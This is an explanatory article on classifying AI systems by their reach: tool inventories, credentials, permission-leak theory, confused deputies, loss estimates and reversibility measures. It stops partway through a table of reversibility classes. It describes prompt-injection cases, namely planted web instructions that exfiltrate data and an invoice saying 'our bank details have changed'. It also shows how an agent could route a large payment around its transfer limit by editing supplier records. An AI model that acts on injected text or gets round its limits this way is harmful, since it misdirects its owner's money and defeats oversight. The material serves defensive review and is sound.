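# Classifying the physical and digital reach of AI systems by what they can act on

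## What reach means and why systems are classified by it

The reach of an AI system is the set of changes it can cause in the world, directly or through others who act on its output. A system that drives a motor has reach over whatever the motor moves, and one that holds the login to a bank account has reach over the money in it. A system that only writes advice also has some reach, through the people who follow it. An action channel is any route by which a system changes something outside itself, such as a motor, a payment interface or write access to a database.

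Safety engineers already classify physical machines in a similar way, grading robots by properties such as mass, speed and force, and vehicle functions by the harm a failure could do. Since 2025, several researchers have proposed comparable ideas, under different names, for AI systems that act through software. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses "efficacy" for an AI system's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal effect on it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses "agency" for what a system can perceive and affect. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) uses "action space" for the set of actions a system can take in the world.

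Reach is narrower than the first two because reading a record changes nothing, so it adds no reach by itself. Reach is wider than action space as Stein uses the term. Stein holds that a system equipped only for reasoning can deceive its users but cannot act. If a deceived user then moves money, the transfer is still within the system's reach.

### Three example systems

Three invented systems serve as worked examples throughout. Two are agents, which are language models that are connected to tools and take several steps towards a goal.

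| System | What it does | Specification | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | Moves goods with an arm on a mobile base | 30 kg moving mass, tool speed 1.5 m/s, force up to 150 N | About 34 joules of kinetic energy |
| Accounts-payable agent | Reads invoices, edits suppliers' bank details, releases transfers | Up to $50,000 per transfer, 200 transfers in an eight-hour day | $10 million a day |
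| Battery agent | Switches home batteries on and off | 2 kW per battery, 150,000 homes | 300 MW |

The robot's energy ceiling of 33.75 joules (½ × 30 × 1.5²) assumes that the whole 30 kg moves at the speed of the tool at the end of the arm. The accounts-payable agent releases a transfer every 2.4 minutes on average. It can also edit bank details, which moves no money directly but determines where later transfers go, including any that a human clerk releases. One 2 kW home battery is about as powerful as a kettle, but 150,000 switching together match a mid-sized power station.

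### Reach, capability and autonomy

Capability is what a system has the skill to do. Autonomy is how far it acts without a person's direction or approval. People often confuse both with reach because the systems in the news tend to have a lot of all three, but a designer can change any one without changing the others.

If the owner of the accounts-payable agent withdraws its authority to release transfers, its reach shrinks to the supplier records, even though the model is the same, reads invoices as well as before, and still works through the day unprompted. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes market transactions worth millions of dollars. They point out that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and surroundings.

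Now suppose the owner restores that authority but has a clerk approve every transfer. The system has less autonomy, but it still has the payment channel, and a transfer is as hard to recall as before. Safin and Balta stress that requiring a person's approval is a choice about autonomy, while reversibility is a property of the action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) shows how much autonomy can vary while everything else stays fixed. It describes five versions of a research assistant with the same model, tools and computer, each defined by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They range from the operator version, in which the user plans the work and the assistant suggests search queries, to the observer version, in which the assistant plans and executes everything while the user watches.

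Capability can also vary while reach stays the same. If the owner swaps in a cheaper and weaker model, the bank credentials still work and the ceiling is still $10 million a day, but the agent misreads invoices more often.

It is ordinary for a system to have high autonomy and hardly any reach, or the reverse. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs all day in the background with nobody checking it, but can call only a calculator. Safin and Balta describe a "supertool" that updates official records or sends formal notices, but only when a human operator triggers each step.

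Reach can still depend on how capable the model is. Stein observes that ChatGPT can get into a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, through a web browser with the user's login, or by running code with the right access tokens. A dedicated tool has a fixed list of functions, so its reach is the same whichever model calls it. A browser or code interpreter is open-ended, so a more capable model can find things to change that a weaker one would miss. Upgrading the model behind a general-purpose tool can therefore extend reach without anyone granting a new permission.

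Safin and Balta also argue that reach and autonomy constrain each other in practice. When people check less of a system's work, they catch fewer of its errors, so a designer who raises autonomy has to limit what the system can affect to what the model can handle alone.

Not every scheme separates the three. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from staff at the oil company ExxonMobil, distinguishes what an agent can do from what its owner permits it to do. It has no separate scale for reach. The capability levels rise as the agent gains tools, and the permission levels rise both as supervision loosens and as the agent's scope grows from a single task to a whole organisation. A reviewer who sees only the permission level cannot tell whether supervision loosened or scope grew, and has to look for the possible damage in a separate risk assessment.

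### Agents, tools and the Model Context Protocol

"Agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which stresses that the language model directs its own process and tool use. The narrower sense above, a language model with tools that takes several steps towards a goal, fits the accounts-payable agent and the battery agent. The warehouse robot's reach is the same whether or not it contains a language model.

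A tool is a function the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. A language model on its own produces only output such as text. To use a tool, it writes the tool's name and the details of the call, such as a supplier and an amount. Ordinary software around the model then runs the function and returns the result, and the model continues. An agent's direct reach is therefore whatever its tools will do with the details it supplies.

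Developers can connect each tool by hand, but many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to external systems, which its maintainers liken to a USB-C port. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026) and donated it to a fund under the Linux Foundation in December 2025 (Anthropic, *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). Stein, who catalogued some 177,000 public MCP tools, calls it the dominant open protocol for such connections. The main developer kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, according to the maintainers' July release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

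An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools. The application that hosts the agent requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The application sends the call to the server, which carries it out and returns the result.

An agent's list of tools can change while the agent is in use. The current Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), allows a server to add or drop tools over time and to offer different tools to callers with different permissions. An agent could therefore gain a payment channel with no change to its model. The maintainers recommend that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but the protocol does not require any particular form of supervision, so that choice is left to whoever builds the application.

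Servers can also label a tool as read-only or destructive, and an application should assume an unlabelled tool is destructive. The maintainers describe these labels as hints that guarantee nothing, because a dishonest server can mark a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Even an accurate label describes only one tool at a time. The same post discusses what the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. A tool that searches email changes nothing by itself. But if the agent also has a web browser and a tool that sends messages, an attacker who plants instructions on a web page may get the agent to send the private data out. Reading tools don't add reach themselves, but they determine what data the acting tools can send out and whose instructions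 might influence how those tools are used. A reviewer therefore has to assess the whole system.

### The vocabulary of functional safety

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with the protective systems a machine relies on to be safe. Its central standard is IEC 61508. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unaltered adoption of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, applies that standard's definitions to AI. The table gives the main terms and adds integrity levels, using the warehouse robot as the example.

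| Term | Meaning | In the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Physical injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | A worker's broken wrist |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The moving arm |
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | How likely the arm is to strike someone, and how badly |
| Equipment under control | The machinery or plant, considered apart from the system that controls it | The arm and its base |
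| Safety function | A function that brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, in a specific hazardous event | Stopping the arm when a person comes too close |
| Integrity level | A grade for how dependable a safety function must be | The grade of that stop |

Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, give the emergency stop and the protective stop as typical safety functions, and draw them as separate from the control system. AI software that plans a robot arm's movements belongs to the control system, while the stop can be a simple circuit that cuts the power when a scanner detects a person. As long as the circuit works, the software can make mistakes without hurting anyone.

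IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Machinery engineers use performance levels (PL) from a to e, and car makers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A to D. The last grade on each scale is the most demanding. Because the grade applies to the safety function, someone who speaks of a "SIL 2 robot" usually means that its stop meets SIL 2. The grade does not measure how well the robot plans its movements.

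These terms fit the battery agent fairly well, since it controls electrical equipment. They fit the accounts-payable agent less well, because a misdirected transfer injures nobody and breaks nothing, and it is debatable whether lost money counts as "damage to property". The technical report mentions that safety functions also reduce the risk of serious economic consequences, but its definition of harm does not include those consequences.

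### What a class decides

A system's class determines how much assurance, limitation and supervision it needs before it runs. Assurance is evidence that the system works as intended, limitation restricts what it can do, and supervision means that a person watches or approves its actions. If a payment agent is in a low class, its owner might only test it on last year's invoices. In a higher class, the owner would also lower the cap on each transfer and have a second person confirm every change of bank details.

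ISO/IEC TR 5469, for example, classifies AI components on two scales. The first records how the component is used, from level A1, where the AI can make automated decisions inside a safety-related system, down to level D, where engineers have isolated it so that it has no effect on any safety function. The second records how far existing safety standards can cover the technology. They cover Class I fully, Class II with additional methods, and Class III not at all. Most deep-learning models fall in Class II or III. The report offers no route to approval for a Class III component at levels A1 to C, because no methods that would reduce the risk enough were known when it was written. The same component at level D needs only the ordinary risk-reduction concepts, because it cannot affect a safety function.

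Zheng and colleagues use levels of autonomy to decide how much supervision an agent needs. A reviewer first establishes what the agent can do, which limits how much autonomy it could have, and then looks for a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even under full human control, the owner has to redesign the application before deploying it. Reversibility weighs heavily in this assessment. They accept that an agent may commit changes to a code repository, because a programmer can restore the old version, but they do not count control commands to a chemical process as reversible.

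The argument for classifying systems by reach is that a reviewer can check an agent's tools and credentials before it runs. The language model's tendencies show up only in testing, which may miss rare failures. Stein argues that the model determines how prone an agent is to misaligned behaviour, and that the agent's tools determine whether this turns into harmful action.

However, a large action space is not itself harm, as Stein also grants. Risk depends on both the severity and the likelihood of harm, and reach mostly affects severity. A class based on reach alone would treat a careful payment agent and a careless one alike. Reach is best understood as an upper limit on the damage a system can do, and an assessor still has to estimate how likely that damage is.

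The scales that researchers have proposed so far are coarse even as ceilings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the size of a system's impact with the kind of environment it acts in, which can be simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that the system affects the world only through human intermediaries. The warehouse robot's environment is plainly physical, but the accounts-payable agent has no obvious place, since it releases transfers without an intermediary and handles no tangible object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present their classification as a heuristic and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could refine it. Safin and Balta put payments at the top of their five levels, with other actions that are hard to undo, so the accounts-payable agent would stay at that level even if its limit per transfer fell from $50,000 to $50.

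## Listing everything the system can act on

To classify a system by its reach, a reviewer first needs a list of its action channels. Robots are a good place to start because mechanical engineers can write most of that list directly from a robot's design.

### Counting the ways a robot can move

Engineers describe a mechanism by its degrees of freedom, the smallest number of coordinates needed to specify the position of every part. The textbook chapter *Configuration Space* gives the example of a door, which has one degree of freedom, the angle of its hinge. A coin lying flat on a table has three, two for its position and one for its orientation.

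A rigid body that moves freely in space has six degrees of freedom. The positions of three points on the body that do not lie in a line determine the position of every other point. The first can go anywhere, which takes three coordinates. The second stays a fixed distance from the first, so it lies on a sphere and takes two more. The third stays a fixed distance from both, so it lies on a circle and takes one more.

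Joints take freedoms away. A hinge between two bodies removes five of the six and leaves one. For a mechanism of N rigid parts (counting the ground as a part) and J joints, Grübler's formula gives:

degrees of freedom = 6 × (N − 1 − J) + the sum of the freedoms of the joints

An arm made of k links hinged in a single chain has k + 1 parts and k joints, so the first term is zero and the arm has k degrees of freedom, one per joint.

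Suppose the warehouse robot's arm has six hinges. Its base rolls on a flat floor, which adds three degrees of freedom, and its gripper opens and closes, which adds one. Ten numbers describe every posture the robot can take. There are infinitely many postures, but a reviewer who knows the range of each number has bounds on them all.

Data sheets tend to count a robot's "axes" instead of its "degrees of freedom", so a "six-axis arm" is an arm with six joints. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft standard, reserves "degree of freedom" for a single body, which has at most six, and advises against using it for the motion of a robot.

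Even in mechanics, a count from the parts list can mislead. The Delta robot, a platform that hangs from three jointed legs, has 15 degrees of freedom by the formula, but only three of them move the platform. The other 12 are rods twisting about their own length. The formula can also undercount, which is more worrying because an engineer who relied on it alone would miss a real motion. For a parallelogram linkage with one redundant bar, it gives zero degrees of freedom, which would make the linkage rigid, but the linkage moves. The error arises because the formula assumes that every joint's constraints are independent, and here they are not.

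The joints also cover only part of the robot's reach. If the robot reports an empty shelf and purchasing software reorders the stock, the order is within the robot's reach even though it involves no joint.

### The same list for software

The reorder is an example of an indirect channel, in which another program, agent or person makes the change in response to the system's output. In a direct channel, the system makes the change itself. An inventory for an agent has to cover both, and five searches will find most of its entries.

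1. Tools. Get the current tool list from every server and application the agent connects to, and write down what each tool changes and where. Test the tools on a dummy account where possible, since the read-only and destructive labels that servers supply are only hints.
2. Credentials. For each password, key or token that the agent or its tools can use, find out from the system that accepts it what the holder may do. This is often more than the tool offers. A payment tool might only make transfers, while the bank login behind it can also add new users.
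3. Network routes. List the machines that the agent's own machine can connect to. Some may accept commands without any credential, such as an old database on an office network.
4. Other agents. If the agent can instruct a second agent, everything the second agent can do on request belongs on the list, so the second agent needs an inventory too.
5. People and programs that act on the output. For each message, report or record that the agent writes, find out who or what reads it and what happens next.

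A checklist of tool types helps catch omissions. Stein borrows one from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which divides action tools into seven kinds: logging in, operating a computer through its screen, running code, using other software such as calendars, controlling physical equipment, contacting people (by phone, for instance) and dealing with other agents. Login tools are easy to overlook. Logging in changes very little by itself, but it gives the system access to whatever the account controls.

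### Tools with no finite list of effects

A tool that releases a bank transfer is much like a robot's joint, because a reviewer can set a range for each of its inputs, the supplier and the amount. An open-ended tool such as a browser or a command line is also one entry in the tool list, but nobody can write out all its effects or give it a range.

Stein calls the first kind of tool narrow-purpose and the second general-purpose, and also classifies tools by function. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. The table shows one of Stein's examples for each combination of purpose and function.

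| | Perception | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow-purpose | Search for event tickets | Work through biomedical research questions | Send cryptocurrency |
| General-purpose | Search the internet | Check any website for accessibility | Operate a computer by mouse clicks |

For a general-purpose action tool, the reviewer has to record the accounts the browser is logged in to, the files the operating system lets the agent alter, and the machines the agent can connect to, instead of the tool's effects. The second and third searches supply this information. If they find nothing that limits what the tool can do, the accurate entry is "anything this account can do".

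An agent that can run code can also write new tools for itself. So far, AI seems to contribute to tool-making mostly through people using coding assistants. Stein found signs of such help in 62% of the MCP servers published in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. Stein expects that monitoring published tools will stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as needed. In that case, someone reviewing a single system couldn't rely on its tool list either.

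### What developers connect agents to

Stein's study gives some idea of how often a reviewer will meet each kind of tool. Stein gathered 73,338 candidate servers from the code-hosting site GitHub and the MCP directory Smithery, and kept the 19,388 that a language model confirmed as real servers with clearly described tools. These servers offered 177,436 tools. The language model then classified the tools as perception, reasoning or action, and as narrow or general. Fourteen experts, who each labelled 100 tools, agreed with the first classification 81% of the time. Six experts agreed with the second 72% of the time, but chance could account for much of that agreement.

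Action tools make up only 36% of published tools, but their share of use rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the rise came from general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools of all kinds, which are the hardest to list, grew from 41% to 50% of use over the same period, and 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers were of servers that can act.

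These percentages are rough because they measure use by downloads, and Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers. A download shows that somebody installed a server, perhaps just to try it, but not which of its tools an agent then called. Stein counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool that reads a calendar and nine that change it, installing it adds nine to the action count even if the agent only reads. Part of the rise could therefore reflect how developers bundle their tools. The direction of the trend is more believable than the exact figures, since browser and computer control exist mainly for acting.

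Stein also rates the stakes of each action tool, using a US Department of Labor survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or money. Each tool gets the score of the occupation it supports, on a scale from 0 to 100, and anything above 75 counts as high-stakes. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as administering computer systems, though finance has more high-stakes tools than this pattern would predict. The method is reasonable for surveying a large market but poor for rating a single tool, because it scores the whole job rather than the tool's action. Stein notes that the medical tools process images and do not authorise prescriptions, but a tool that did either would get a doctor's score.

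A later count, *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, is about four times as large. It covers 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers, collected from seven public directories in May 2026. Part of the difference probably comes from its wider search and from Stein's stricter filter, which dropped GitHub projects with no stars. Software work dominates both counts. Neither includes the tools that companies build for their own systems and never publish, which may well be the ones that reach payroll, customer records and bank accounts.

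Cohere found that only 2.6% of tools carry out a recognised work task from start to finish. The test excludes any tool that handles one step of a process that a person still coordinates, so the low figure doesn't show that agents have little reach. For example, releasing a transfer is one step in paying a bill, so a tool that can send $50,000 might well fail the test. Most of the categories of work that Cohere found among the remaining tools are single steps like this. Cohere also counts the tools that developers have published rather than the tools people use, so its count neither supports nor undermines the rise that Stein reports.

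### Why indirect reach is hard to bound

A reviewer can inspect a tool or a credential, but indirect channels are harder to inspect because they depend on what other people and programs do later, including passing on permissions. Computer scientists studied a simplified version of this problem in the 1970s.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a computer's permissions as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is a file or other object, and each cell lists the rights that the user or program has over the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command first checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys users and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give a colleague the right to read it. A right "leaks" if some sequence of commands adds it to a cell that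 did not already contain it.

They proved that whether a right can leak is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every set of commands and every starting table. The proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a user, and the symbol on the square becomes a right the user holds over itself. Ownership rights link each square to the next, and one further right marks the machine's position and state. Each step of the machine becomes a command. One particular right then leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict this for every machine.

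Despite this result, Harrison and colleagues stress that someone may still be able to prove that a particular system is safe. They also found that an algorithm can decide whether a system is safe if every command performs only one operation, though they consider such systems unrealistically simple. (Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the paper's proof of how hard this case is to compute.) The question is also decidable if no command can create new users or objects, but answering it probably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the table.

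Tools that create accounts, start new agents or change permissions are a special concern for an inventory, because an agent can use them to expand its otherwise fixed set of rights while a reviewer is still listing those rights. Such tools are in common use. In Stein's data, the most popular server for high-stakes actions worldwide manages permissions in Google Workspace.

Another way to get an answer is to restrict the commands. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with a system, also from 1976, in which the time needed to answer the question grows only in proportion to the system's size. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* presents this system, the take-grant model, as a diagram of users and objects with arrows for the rights between them. If Ann has a "take" right over Bob, she can acquire any right that Bob has. If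 she has a "grant" right over him, she can give him any right of her own. The only other rules let a user create something new or give up a right. Because the rules never vary, an algorithm only has to look for a suitable path of take and grant arrows, however many new objects users might create. The model is too simple for many real systems because its rules cannot include conditions such as "up to $50,000" or "only with a second signature".

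Bishop also covers information that moves without a transfer of rights. Someone who is shown a document learns its contents, even without permission to open it. The model has further rules for tracing these flows, for example when one user writes to a file that another user reads. Information flows in a similar way from an AI system to the people who act on its output. If a clerk sends money to an account number that the accounts-payable agent has edited, the agent has influenced the payment without gaining the clerk's authority. Bishop assumes that any information that can flow has flowed, and a reviewer should start from the same assumption. The model shows whom the information can reach, but the reviewer still has to work out what those people would do with it.

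### The confused deputy

A program can also use its rights for someone else's purposes without handing them over. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler wrote over it, destroying the billing information.

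The user never had the right to change the billing file, so a list of the user's own permissions would not have included it. The compiler had authority from both the user and the company, and no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file. A program that lets someone use its rights in this way is called a confused deputy. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and authorises the holder to write to it. The user would have had to supply a token for the debugging file, and could not have supplied one for the billing file.

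Agents can be tricked into misusing their owner's credentials because they read material from strangers while holding them. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from a software-security company, predicts that agents will multiply this problem. If an invoice contains the sentence "our bank details have changed", the accounts-payable agent may update the company's records, even though the sender has no right to change them. The inventory should therefore list who can send text to the agent alongside what the agent can change.

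The roles can also be reversed, with the clerk acting as the agent's deputy. This affects how far a reviewer needs to trace an indirect channel. Harrison and colleagues recommend removing trusted users from the table before asking whether a right can leak, since the owner of a file can always give access away. That works for permissions but not for output, because an honest clerk who trusts an incorrect supplier record will still send the money to the wrong account.

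Tracing can reasonably stop at the first check that relies on nothing the agent can write. An example is a clerk phoning the supplier on the number in the signed contract. If the clerk takes the number from a record the agent can edit, the tracing has to continue.

### The accounts-payable agent's channels

We complete this agent's inventory by assuming that it has no browser or command line, its machine can connect only to the accounting system and the bank, and it instructs no other agents. A clerk uses the same supplier records to release every payment above the agent's $50,000 limit.

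| Channel | Type | What changes | Who or what completes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release a transfer | Direct | Up to $50,000 leaves the company's account | The bank |
| Edit a supplier's bank details | Direct | The supplier's record | The accounting system |
| Edit bank details before the clerk pays | Indirect | A payment above $50,000 goes to the wrong account | The clerk, then the bank |
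| Leave an invoice unpaid | Indirect | Deliveries stop | The supplier |
| Use the bank login outside the transfer tool | Closed at present | Whatever the bank lets the login do | The bank |

The table has no row for reading invoices, because reading them changes nothing. However, a note beside the table should record that anyone who can send the company an invoice can give the agent text to read.

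A tool-by-tool review is most likely to miss the third row. Suppose the company owes a supplier $400,000. The agent cannot release that payment, which is eight times its limit. But if it changes the supplier's account number before the clerk pays the bill, the whole sum goes to the wrong account. The agent's log shows only an edit to a record, and the bank's shows a payment by an authorised employee. The payment also does not count towards the agent's ceiling of $10 million a day, which covers only the transfers in the first row.

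The last row depends on the assumptions. If the owner later gives the agent a browser to look up suppliers' websites, and the browser has the bank password saved, the agent can log in to the bank's own site. The channel is then open, and the bank's limits for that login apply instead of the $50,000 limit set in the transfer tool.

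## Measuring how much, how fast and how reversibly each channel acts

An inventory lists what a system can change, but not how much damage each channel could do. For that, a reviewer needs five more entries per channel:

- Size of one action: the most that a single action can change, such as the amount of a transfer.
- Rate: how many actions the system can take in an hour.
- Parties affected: how many people, companies or machines one action touches.
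- Delay before intervention: how long the system could go on acting after a fault begins, before a person or another program stops it.
- Reversibility: whether anyone can restore the earlier state, who that is, and what it costs them.

If one action affects many parties, its size is the total over all of them. A command from the battery agent to every home therefore has a size of 300 MW, rather than the 2 kW for a single home.

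### Loss before intervention

Size, rate and delay give a rough estimate of the damage a channel could do before anyone stops it:

loss before intervention = size × rate × delay

The accounts-payable agent can send $50,000 per transfer and averages 25 transfers an hour. If the finance team needs an hour to notice a fault and cut off the agent's access, the loss is $50,000 × 25 × 1 = $1.25 million. If nobody looks until the end of the eight-hour day, the loss is $10 million.

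The delay is usually the hardest number to estimate, because it includes the time to notice the fault and decide what to do as well as the time to switch the agent off. If nobody is monitoring the agent, the delay can be long even when the stop button works in a second.

The rate of 25 transfers an hour is only an average. If the only limit is 200 transfers a day, a faulty agent could send all 200 in the first few minutes, and the loss within the hour would be $10 million. The reviewer should therefore use the fastest rate that the controls allow.

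A slow channel can do as much damage as a fast one if the problem goes unnoticed for long enough. Suppose the agent changes the bank details of ten suppliers, the clerk pays each supplier $400,000 a month, and the first complaint about a missing payment arrives after a month. The ten edits cause a loss of 10 × $400,000 = $4 million.

The estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that every action during the delay is harmful and that the company recovers none of the money. How much it could recover depends partly on when a payment becomes final. The formula also assumes that harm builds up action by action, so it doesn't suit a robot arm, which can strike someone before anyone has time to react. For a robot arm, the size of a single action matters instead.

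### Reachable sets

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems such as aircraft and chemical plants, has a more general version of this estimate called the reachable set. It contains every state a system could be in at a given time, based on where the system starts and which inputs its controller can apply. If the warehouse robot's tool moves at up to 1.5 m/s, it will be within 3 metres of its current position two seconds from now. If the company's account holds $20 million and only the agent draws on it, the balance an hour from now will be between $18.75 million and $20 million. The lower figure is the starting balance minus the loss before intervention.

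Engineers also use reachability to keep systems safe. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a family of methods that require a system to always be able to return to a safe region. A mobile robot under such a rule would never drive too fast to stop before the next wall.

Calculating a reachable set requires a model of how the system's state changes. Engineers have good models of robot arms, and a bank balance is easy to model, but nobody has such a model for an agent with a web browser. Reachable sets of different kinds are also hard to compare, because there is no common unit for 3 metres and $1.25 million.

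### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a common unit in *Empowerment* (2005). Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and the state that follows, measured in bits:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

I(A; S) = Σ p(a, s) × log₂ [ p(a, s) / (p(a) × p(s)) ]

Here A is the action and S is the later state. Mutual information is how much an observer learns, on average, about the agent's action by seeing the later state. The maximum is over p(a), the probabilities of the agent choosing each action, because empowerment concerns what the agent could do, not what it usually does.

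Suppose an agent can either send a payment or not, and the account balance shows which it did. If it does each half the time, the two possible combinations of action and state each have probability ½. The product p(a) × p(s) is ¼ for both, so the sum is 2 × ½ × log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which is the maximum. If the agent sent the payment 90% of the time, the observer would learn only 0.47 bits, because the result would be easier to predict. If the bank rejected one payment in ten at random, the maximum would fall to about 0.76 bits, and if the payment tool were disconnected, it would be zero.

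When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes an observer can tell apart, so measuring it amounts to counting the states in the reachable set.

This makes it a poor measure of reach, because it ignores what the outcomes are worth. An agent that picks one of 1,024 font colours for a report scores 10 bits, while one that decides whether to send $10 million scores 1 bit. An agent that can send any whole number of dollars up to $50,000 scores 15.6 bits. Raising its limit a thousandfold, to $50 million, adds about 10 bits, the same as the choice of font colour. Counting the amounts in cents instead of dollars adds another 6.6 bits, although the potential loss is no larger.

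The measure ignores value by design. *Empowerment: An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) explains that the measure should apply to any agent in any world. It treats money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and sugar around a bacterium in the same way. The research was largely about why organisms might prefer to keep their options open when they have no particular goal.

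Empowerment in its original form also counts only the effects the agent can sense. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, describe it as the options "available and visible to the organism". If an agent's email leads a clerk to make a payment but the agent never learns of it, this measure would not count the payment, even though it is within the agent's reach.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that ignoring what a person values can be arbitrarily bad. In one example, an assistant can give a person control of either seven useless switches or four outcomes that the person might want. Over three steps, flipping one switch or none at each step gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. Reaching one of the four outcomes at one of the three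 steps, or none at all, gives 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant built to maximise the person's empowerment would offer the switches. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

An alternative to empowerment starts from a list of goals and combines the probabilities that a person would attain each one if they pursued it. A reviewer could adapt this by listing harmful outcomes and estimating how likely the agent would be to bring about each one if it tried. Trivial choices such as font colours would then drop out of the score, but whoever writes the list will probably leave something off it.

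### Relative reachability

Empowerment measures how many options an agent has, whereas reversibility depends on which options an action destroys. Krakovna and colleagues wanted to train agents to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room, without having to list every possible side effect. Their measure, relative reachability, compares the current state with a baseline, which is the state the world would otherwise have been in:

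d = the average over all states s of max( R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0 )

R(x; s) is the probability of eventually reaching state s from state x by the best possible route. Another version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach. The agent loses reward in proportion to d.

Suppose a folder holds three files with no backups, and the agent can delete any of them. Each file is either present or gone, so there are eight possible states, all reachable at the start. Deleting one file puts the four states that contain it out of reach, so d = 4/8 = 0.5. Deleting all three leaves one reachable state, so d = 7/8 = 0.875. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so once the agent has deleted one file, the penalty gives it no reason to spare the others.

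Krakovna and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route left the box stuck in a corner. The agent took that route under the simpler measure, but under relative reachability it took a slightly longer one that left the box movable.

The choice of baseline also matters. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent may take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it is irreversible. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt may put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken in that world. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both problems in the tests.

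However, doing nothing can cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash, so spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty. A do-nothing baseline has the same problem with the accounts-payable agent, because leaving an invoice unpaid would score zero even if the supplier then stopped deliveries.

Relative reachability is also less sensitive to scale than it appears. Deleting one file scores 0.5 whether the folder holds three files or three thousand. Deleting the lunch menu scores the same as deleting the payroll, unless someone gives the states different weights, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest. They acknowledge that the exact calculation is feasible only in very simple worlds because it covers every pair of states, which means no reviewer could do it for a real accounting system.

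### The Model Context Protocol's own labels

The practical alternative is to sort actions into a few classes. The read-only and destructive labels on MCP tools are a start. They are two of the four optional hints the protocol has included since March 2025.

| Hint | What it describes | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | The tool may destroy or overwrite, not just add | Yes |
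| Idempotent | Repeating the same call is safe | No |
| Open-world | The tool deals with people or systems outside its own domain | Yes |

According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, applications most often use the hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation.

None of the four hints indicates whether anyone can undo the action, and "destructive" is a poor substitute. Sending an email only adds a message, so an honest developer could label it non-destructive, even though nobody can undo it once the recipient has read it. Deleting a file is destructive but may be easy to reverse from the version history. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), a software project's blog post, mentions a proposal to add a hint for reversible effects.

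### Reversibility classes

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint from Two Much Labs in Singapore, sorts the actions of AI agents into five classes and suggests a policy for each.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there | Act, then notify |
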